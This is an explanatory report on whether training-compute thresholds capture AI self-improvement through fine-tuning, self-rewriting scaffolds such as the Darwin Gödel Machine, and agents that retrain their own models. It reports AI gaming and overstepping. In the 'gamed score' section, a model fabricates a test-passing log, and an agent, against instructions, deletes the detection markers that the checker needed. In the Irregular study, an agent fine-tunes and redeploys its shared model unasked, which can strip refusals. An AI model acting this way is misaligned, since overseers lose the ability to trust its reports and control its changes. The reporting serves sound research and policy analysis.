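# Training-compute thresholds and AI self-improvement through fine-tuning, scaffolds and inference

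## What compute thresholds measure and what it costs to modify a model

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first such threshold in October 2023, and that President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The method is still used in the European Union, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and in California, with one of 10^26.

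These rules suit models that a developer builds once, at great expense, and then sells or publishes. Many models keep changing after that point. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it a little further, rebuild the software around it, or let it work longer on each problem. AI systems now do some of this work themselves. Whether a threshold captures these improvements depends on what it counts.

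### From training to use

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and it ordinarily doesn't change the weights.

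Training changes a model's weights. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal but tends to continue a question rather than answer it, which post-training corrects. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers or solved programming tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying supplied answers. A software test, a human or another model grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes the well-graded ones more likely. Producing these attempts requires a lot of inference, which makes it harder to count training compute.

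Most models in serious use also sit inside a scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a model coupled with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Other researchers call the scaffold a harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. The scaffold is ordinary software, so a programmer or the agent itself can edit it without training anything.

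### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second.

Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training does the same work and then a second pass backwards through the model, to find how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which brings training to about 6 FLOP:

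training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Both estimates leave out some computation, notably the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. They are good enough to show whether a model is above or below a legal threshold, unless the model is very close to it.

A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Compute estimates for these models should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise treats training compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps. According to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion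 parameters, of which only 5.1 billion are active. Generating each token therefore takes about 10^10 FLOP, while a conventional model of the same size would need 23 times as much.

The 70B example is a hypothetical but ordinary open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
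| Original training, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) | 6.3×10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |
| One fine-tuning round, 100 million tokens | 6 × (7×10^10) × 10^8 | 4.2×10^19 | 0.00042% | 0.000042% |
| Generating 10 billion tokens | 2 × (7×10^10) × 10^10 | 1.4×10^21 | 0.014% | 0.0014% |

The original model took 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train, which is below both thresholds but not far below the lower one, 10^25. The fine-tuning round uses 1/150,000 as much compute as the original training. It would take about 88,000 such rounds, or one a day for 240 years, to bring the total to 10^25.

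Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the fine-tuning round takes a day and a half, processing the 10 billion tokens takes seven and a half weeks, and the original training takes about 640 years. They also estimate that renting chips for 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, at a price they call optimistic. At the same price, the original training costs $4.4 million and the fine-tuning round costs $30. Real bills are higher, because chips rarely reach their rated speed and a 70-billion-parameter model needs several of them just to fit in memory, but these corrections are too small to close the gap of five orders of magnitude between fine-tuning and the original training.

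The operations in the two smaller rows of the table are often combined. Suppose the model writes 10 billion tokens of attempted solutions, and a developer uses automatic tests to select the best 1% and fine-tunes the model on those 100 million tokens. This uses about 1.44×10^21 FLOP, 97% of it for inference. A regulator who counts only the fine-tuning would get a figure 34 times smaller than one who counts everything, but both figures would be less than a thirtieth of one percent of the original training compute.

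### Why lawmakers count training compute

Heim and Koessler wrote the fullest defence of these rules, and most of their case is practical. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, so duties can apply while there is still time to secure or test the model. Cloud companies can check the estimate against the use of their chips without seeing the code or data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold keeps universities and small firms out of scope. Compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can deliberately lower a model's score on an ability test and lose very little.

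The remaining argument is that compute roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, a relationship described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. None of these links is tight, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to determine which developers must report and test, and then choose safeguards based on the test results. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without requiring proof that the platforms do any harm.

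In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the proxy is too poor even for much of that. She calls the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Her main evidence is that small models can beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and on one public leaderboard the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. It still shows that data and method matter a great deal.

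Hooker's complaints about the unit itself bear more directly on modified models. Training FLOP leaves out whatever a model gains from longer reasoning, retrieved documents or tools during use. It also describes a single model, while many products chain several together. Developers continue training one another's published models, so nobody may have a full count of the compute used. Her question of whether to count every expert in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones is easy to answer, because a count of the operations the chips performed in training already includes every expert's work. Her observation that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 is harder to answer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of her argument written for policymakers, quotes the European Commission's reasoning that the abilities of models above its line "are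 not yet well enough understood". That is a reason for caution about the largest models of the day, but it weakens as models above the line become common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of using compute as a filter. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since both consider compute an imperfect measure and want to use it alongside others. They disagree mostly about how quickly it will become less reliable. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, so that regulators can keep up by revising the threshold.

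Revising the threshold works for models trained from scratch but does much less for modified ones. The 70B model's fine-tuning round changed its total compute by one part in 150,000, so in practice no fixed threshold, however often a regulator revises it, will exclude the original model and cover the fine-tuned one.

Heim and Koessler recognize the problem but recommend counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew), and measuring every fine-tuned version again would create too much paperwork for developers. The second reason concerns only the compute total, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that fine-tuning hardly changes the model. They suggest that regulators set the threshold with a safety margin of about a factor of ten and test enhanced versions from time to time. They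 also expected that post-training would not let models "leapfrog" rivals with orders of magnitude more pre-training. That expectation has only partly held up. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI, in an article listed on its *AI software progress* page, explained that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5's post-training was a large investment, unlike a $30 fine-tune, but the case still counts against ranking models by the size of their first training run.

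### What a cheap improvement is worth

To compare a modification's cost with its effect, researchers need a common unit for effects. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Researchers improve a model trained with compute C, measure its new score on some test, and estimate C′, the training compute that an unimproved model of the same family would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C. An improvement with a gain of 5 raised that score as much as five times the training compute would have.

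Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments. They could often estimate only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single figure. Most of the techniques they examined had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original compute, and it beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute on tests of facts and arithmetic. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain above 10 on a programming test with no extra training, though it used about 80 times as much inference. Another technique had models write their own programming puzzles and then trained them on the solutions that passed a check,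 which took about 0.04% of the original compute.

These gains pose a problem for a FLOP threshold. For the 70B model in the example, a gain of 1.6 is enough to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and a gain of 16 is enough to match one trained with 10^26, but the official count stays at 6.3×10^24. The comparison holds only for the test on which the gain was measured, because pre-training improves a model at nearly everything, while learning to use a calculator helps with only some tasks. Davidson and colleagues note this limit, and they leave open how the gains combine or change with model size.

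Their survey is now dated, and later work has tested parts of it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, examined models trained to reason at length before answering. On hard science and mathematics questions, the early ones had gains of around 10, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 100, for probably less than 20% more training compute. About half of the gain came from the new training and half from the longer reasoning. That split depends on Epoch's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Unlike most of the 2023 techniques, this technique helped on the great majority of the benchmarks that Epoch checked.

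Other results suggest that such gains should not simply be multiplied together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switched improvements in pre-training methods on and off in very small models. Together, the improvements were equivalent to 7.9 times as much compute, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most valuable innovations help more at larger scale, and concluded that progress has favoured builders with the most compute. By contrast, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability may fall sixtyfold in a year. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compared finished models with all their post-training, while Gundlach and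 colleagues isolated pre-training methods. If both are right, much of the recent catch-up came from the stages after pre-training, which measurements of pre-training alone leave out.

### Three routes to self-improvement

A self-improvement loop is a repeated process in which an AI system proposes, makes and tests changes to itself or its successor. The loop depends on the testing because, as Chen and colleagues stress, "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey describe bounded loops in which people still audit the results. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses "recursive" only for loops in which a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. This includes an agent that rewrites the code it uses to rewrite code, but not one that adds to its notes under a fixed routine.

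Sources disagree on whether self-improvement loops on models behind the frontier can become dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed frontier models' lead of about six months leaves time to prepare, while *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* objects that forecasters wrongly ignore powerful models already in wide circulation. The narrower question here is whether such a loop would trigger the rules at all.

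In a self-improvement loop, a system can change its own weights by generating examples or attempts, keeping the good ones, and training on them. Of the three routes, only this one adds to training compute, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The gains are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them.

The system can also change the scaffold, which Ren and colleagues describe as usually faster and easier to reverse. This adds nothing to training compute, because writing and testing new versions uses only inference. The effect varies a good deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of software-repair tasks in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. Better models seem to gain less from a better scaffold. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the OpenHands scaffold beat a minimal one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with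 Claude 4 Sonnet, although the advantage did not shrink steadily in every family of models. If that pattern holds, the improvement that a rule misses by ignoring scaffolds is largest for the weakest models.

The third route is to use more inference, either through longer reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing among them. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models with more training compute score higher at any given inference budget, so extra inference improves a model's results but doesn't fully make up for less training. Chen and colleagues note that an improved answer is also lost when the episode that produced it ends. The gains last only if the system stores them as training data or as a better scaffold, in which case inference is contributing to one of the other routes. Ruiloba Portilla judges that the conditions are in place for a loop that turns a model's outputs into training data,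 because smaller models and falling prices make good synthetic data cheap, but cannot tell from public data whether any laboratory is running one.

Real systems combine these routes. *SIA* (2026) describes one that edits its scaffold until the gains level off and then updates its weights. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights while it works on a user's problem, so the same computation is both training and use. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns regulators against relying on whether the weights are frozen. That check detects test-time training but misses an agent that keeps extending its scaffold without changing its weights.

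## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A count of training compute misses scaffold rewriting more completely than any other route to self-improvement, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-documented example of this route. The name goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system changes its code, attempts a set of programming tasks with the new version, and records the score.

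### How the loop works

The loop starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold written in Python. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays frozen, and the agent can edit only the scaffold. The researchers didn't have the model's weights, since they paid to use it over the internet. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the first version crude. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, and the second tool could edit a file only by replacing all of it.

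An archive holds the agents made so far, along with their scores. In each round the program picks a parent from the archive at random, with these weights:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The score is the share of tasks the agent solved, and a working child is one that can still edit code. An agent with a score of 50% and no children has a weight of 0.5, while one with a score of 20% and no children has a weight of about 0.05. The better agent's weight also drops to 0.05 once it has nine working children. The formula therefore favours high-scoring agents with few working children, but weak agents always have some chance of being selected.

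Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, producing a new agent, the child.

The program tests each child in stages because testing is expensive. On the main benchmark, every child attempts 10 tasks. A child that can still edit code attempts 50 more. If it then scores above 40% and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. The program archives any child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. About half of the children qualified, and the program discarded the rest.

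A child can later become a parent, so a better editing tool helps with the next round of edits as well as with the test tasks. The recursion is limited because the agents could not change the human-written rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the instructions for diagnosing failures. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes part of this restriction with a version that can also edit its procedure for proposing improvements and that works on tasks other than coding.

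### What the search found

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems, checked by people for solvability, from open-source Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The share of tasks solved, measured on a subset, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of 225 smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. That run used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the test tasks.

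The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single passage in it. They also began to make several attempts at a task, have a model pick the best one, and consider earlier attempts when making new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset, so they differ from the full-benchmark figures.

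| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points when its editor never improved. Most of the gain therefore came from a capable model making and testing many changes to a crude program, and self-reference accounts for perhaps a third. That third is uncertain, because the full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The archive made a much larger difference, because without it one bad edit damaged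 every later version.

### A gamed score

The loop improves whatever the test measures, and in a side experiment it learned to defeat the test. When its input grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with the University of British Columbia, describes a case in which the model made up a log of passing software tests that had never run. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

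Zhang and colleagues used the loop to try to fix this fault. They added special markers to the record of every real tool call, and a checker counted a fake call whenever the markers appeared in the model's own text. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 out of 2 without tampering with the markers. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after two edits, but it had not fixed the fault. Against explicit instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers, which the checker needed to detect fake calls.

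The agents couldn't read the checking code during this experiment. Such cheating happened more often when the researchers left the code visible. The researchers caught the agent with the perfect score because the archive keeps every code change, but this safeguard works only if somebody reads the changes. They report no such cheating in the main coding runs, although o1 saw the hidden tests when it diagnosed failures and could in principle have passed on the answers. They inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded solutions.

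### A simpler loop and a better search

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes a simpler loop. It also keeps past agents, but the best one so far always makes the next edit. Half of an agent's rating depends on test scores, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

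The agent's score fluctuated, from 47% after nine rounds to 27% after thirteen and 53% after fourteen. With only 50 tasks, chance alone shifts a score near 50% by about 7 points in either direction, so the highest score in the series probably overstates the agent's ability. The starting score was also artificially low because Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes. An agent that merely works faster solves more tasks under such a limit, and they acknowledge that much of the early gain came from faster file editing.

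Both loops treat an agent's own score as a sign of how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption and found it weak. Their system instead judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants:

estimated promise = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose an agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 50 of 80. Its own score is 40%, but its estimated promise is 54/90, or 60%. For each agent, the program draws a random value from a range around this estimate, which is wider when there have been fewer tests. It then edits the agent with the highest value. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a poor one early.

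Wang and colleagues tested the measure by comparing each agent's estimated promise with the best score among its descendants, excluding results that would have made the comparison circular. On SWE-bench the correlation was 0.78, against 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the new measure's lead shrinks on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41) but grows on Polyglot. With or without it, a single test of one version is a poor guide to what its successors will be able to do, which is a problem for any rule that tests a system only once.

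The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final score was only modestly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Both started at 40% on 60 tasks; the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, with 8,000 individual tests, it raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%.

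### Successors and open-weight models

Research on such loops has grown quickly. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 representative works from 2025 and 2026 on scaffold design and self-evolving agents. One system that Ren and colleagues describe, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task, so it has no separate improvement phase to inspect.

Several self-improvement loops now run on open-weight models. For their Polyglot runs, Wang and colleagues used one of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder models to edit the agent and a smaller one to take the tests, and the score rose from 20.3% to 30.5%. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking results. Earlier systems edit an agent based on one failed task. This system can also base an edit on a comparison of the agent's behaviour on two tasks, or of two agents from separate branches on the same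 task.

Liu and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. With 200 tests and 24 edits, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on a Polyglot subset. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, given the same budget and starting agent, reached 73.3% and 77.9%. Each experiment needed one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips for two to four days. The cost of repeating the experiments limited the number of independent runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

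### No training compute, and little inference

None of these loops changes the model's weights, so they add no training compute. The 70B example's total would stay at 6.3×10^24 FLOP however many rounds a loop completed. The same is true for a closed model that the user only rents.

All the computation is inference. None of the four groups reports it in FLOP, but their bills and test counts allow a rough estimate. The averages reported by Robeyns and colleagues work out at about 0.26 million tokens and $2.02 per task, or about 127,000 tokens per dollar. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run relied mainly on the same Claude model, so the same rate can be used to convert its bill to tokens. For the two later systems, the estimate uses 1.09 million tokens per task, the figure for the leading model in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI. The estimate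 assumes that an edit takes as many tokens as a test, since Liu and colleagues found the two to be of similar magnitude. It also assumes about 220 edits in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run, the number its scheduling rule allows after 8,000 tests.

The table converts these tokens into FLOP as if each loop had run on the 70B model, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Loop | Basis | Tokens | Inference FLOP on the 70B model | Share of original training |
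|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | $7,000 | 0.9 billion | 1.2×10^20 | 0.002% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | $22,000 | 2.8 billion | 3.9×10^20 | 0.006% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, long run | 8,220 tests and edits | 9.0 billion | 1.3×10^21 | 0.02% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 224 tests and edits | 0.24 billion | 3.4×10^19 | 0.0005% |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. They are too high in one respect, because agents reread the same text many times and servers store part of that work instead of repeating it. They would be too low if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published, is larger than assumed here. Even with ten times as many active parameters, the Darwin Gödel Machine's run would have taken 3.9×10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the 10^25 threshold.

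A separate upper limit on compute comes from the hardware. Eight H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, can do at most 2.8×10^21 FLOP in 96 hours, the length of Liu and colleagues' longest run. Their small model probably needed less than a thousandth of that.

A rule that added this inference to the training total would therefore barely change the total. After the loop in the table that used the most compute, the 70B model's total would rise from 6.300×10^24 to 6.301×10^24 FLOP. Whether a regulator could measure inference at all is a separate problem.

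Most of the money goes on testing rather than rewriting. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. If the 41 or so working child agents were each tested on 60 tasks and the others on 10, testing cost about $16,600, or three quarters of the total. Better search has already reduced this expense. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all their experiments, including runs of the two older systems.

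### How far the gains carry

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold also improved scores with other models and on another benchmark. This matters to a regulator because a scaffold that helped only one model on one benchmark would be of little concern. The scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23% to 33%. It also doubled the Polyglot score, from 14.2% to 28.9%, although the self-improvement loop had never used Polyglot tasks.

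The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly to another benchmark and to other models. It raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. On Polyglot, it added 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three tasks each. These results suggest that the scaffold had mostly corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues cite them as further evidence of generality.

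Later tests gave mixed results too. Wang and colleagues' best agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen tasks from a related benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' trials, a scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot lowered the score on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 13.3%, while the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold raised it to 26.7%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

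The evidence suggests that gains from this kind of self-improvement are limited outside programming. Robeyns and colleagues also ran their loop on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where it brought almost no improvement. The reasoning model inside the agent already did well on these questions, and the agent often just passed them to the model. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

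Newer models also leave little room for improvement on the original benchmark. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%. Both used mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with a command line and no special tools. Some of that rise may come from models having seen the answers. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark because solutions had leaked into training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It also audited the tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct code.

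Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it scored 45% in their starting scaffold and 75% in the evolved one, still more than 20 points below its score in mini-SWE-agent. This is only a rough comparison, because the task sets, limits and possibly the model versions differ. But it suggests that much of the 30-point gain came from fixing a starting scaffold that suited the model poorly, and that a simple program written by people could have achieved the same gain.

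That weakens the case that these loops get more out of a model than good engineering already does. Scaffolds still matter, though. When Epoch AI moved its *SWE-bench Verified* page to a new scaffold, new test environments and higher token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the same models. Zhang and colleagues accept that stronger models need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, but argue that longer and more complex work will still require external memory, parallel attempts and independent checks, which a model cannot supply from its weights alone.

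## An agent that fine-tuned the model it ran on

When an agent edits only its scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, it adds no training compute for a rule to count. Retraining its model's weights does add some, though usually not much. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent that retrained its own model without being asked to train anything.

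### A bug fix that changed the model

Irregular built a system in which one copy of an open-weight model powered a coding agent and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights, as they might at a company that hosts its own model and reuses it wherever it can.

The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had made up. For instance, a request for a new column with each row's rating minus 1.09 should produce a one-line kelp command that names the table and defines the new column. At first the application got none of the test queries right, so any later success had to come from the agent's changes.

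Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version. It traced the errors to the model that it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and replaced the old version with the new one. The new version then ran both the application and every later instance of the coding agent.

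Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when training tools and weights were available, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested training, but they completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it. The experiment also favoured fine-tuning, because a model that has never seen a language clearly needs training, whereas many ordinary software faults lie in the code around the model. The study therefore shows that an agent can fine-tune the model it runs on without being prompted to, but provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary maintenance work.

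In further experiments, Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. An update could also remove a refusal that the model had learned. These changes reached every service and agent that used the shared weights. Irregular recommends that operators decide explicitly whether an agent may modify the model, and evaluate and approve the result separately. A legal duty to report modifications is of little use if the operator thinks the agent has merely fixed a bug.

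A repair like this needs very little compute. Suppose an agent fine-tunes the 70B example on 10,000 pairs of requests and commands, each pair 100 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That is 3 million tokens and 1.3×10^18 FLOP, or 3% of the compute used in the running example's fine-tuning round. One H100 chip at its rated speed would take about 20 minutes and cost roughly a dollar. The model's total training compute would rise by one part in five million.

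### Scaffold first, then weights

Other researchers build systems that change weights on purpose. In *SIA*, from the company Hexo Labs, one language model writes a first scaffold for a task and a second model uses it to attempt the task. A third reads the full log of the attempts and decides whether to edit the scaffold or train the second model. It also picks the training method once scaffold edits stop helping.

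The model being trained was gpt-oss-120b, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scaffolds and made the decisions. The trained model therefore did not direct its own improvement, and the loop depended on a closed model that its users could pay to use but could not download.

| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold | Weight updates added | Earlier best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
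| Speeding up a program for an H100 chip (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Training helped on every task, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The abstract of a conference version, *SIA-W*, gives the gains over the best scaffold as 16 percentage points on the first task, 19% less running time for the chip program and 19% better denoising. The table implies 20 points, 92% and 20%, so the two versions differ widely only on the chip program.

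The legal result may also overstate accuracy on new cases. The model wrote scripts that trained a conventional text classifier, rather than classifying the cases itself. During the weight updates, the system ran those scripts against the test cases and used the results as the reward, so the 70.1% partly reflects optimisation for those cases.

*SIA* argues that weight updates supply domain knowledge that no scaffold can. Its gene-data result only weakly supports this. The improvement came from two lines of code that set negative values to zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers, since the data are counts. The scaffold-only loop never found those lines, but a programmer could quickly have added them to a scaffold. Hexo Labs also acknowledges that the scaffold and the weights both adapt to the same automatic grader. The combination can end up suited to that grader and fragile if either the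 scaffold or the weights change.

Training doesn't always beat scaffolding either. *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of agents that repair software security flaws, found that learning the whole scaffold brought larger gains than updating the weights on the same data. The learned scaffold made the model test its repair and revise it until the flaw no longer appeared, which compensated for a weakness that training had not fixed.

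### Models that write their own training data

The systems above still need tasks or examples from people. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training data from a text it was given. Their system, SEAL, calls each piece of such data a self-edit. The model reads a passage and writes out several implications of it. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on these sentences, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text:

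updated weights = fine-tune(current weights, self-edit)

reward = 1 if the updated model answers better, otherwise 0

For each passage, only the self-edit that produces the largest improvement receives the reward. The original model then trains on the rewarded self-edits, so it gets better at writing material it can learn from.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the raw passages, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on SEAL's self-edits. The self-edits worked slightly better than training data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to prepare its own training material, at least when someone supplies the passages and the questions.

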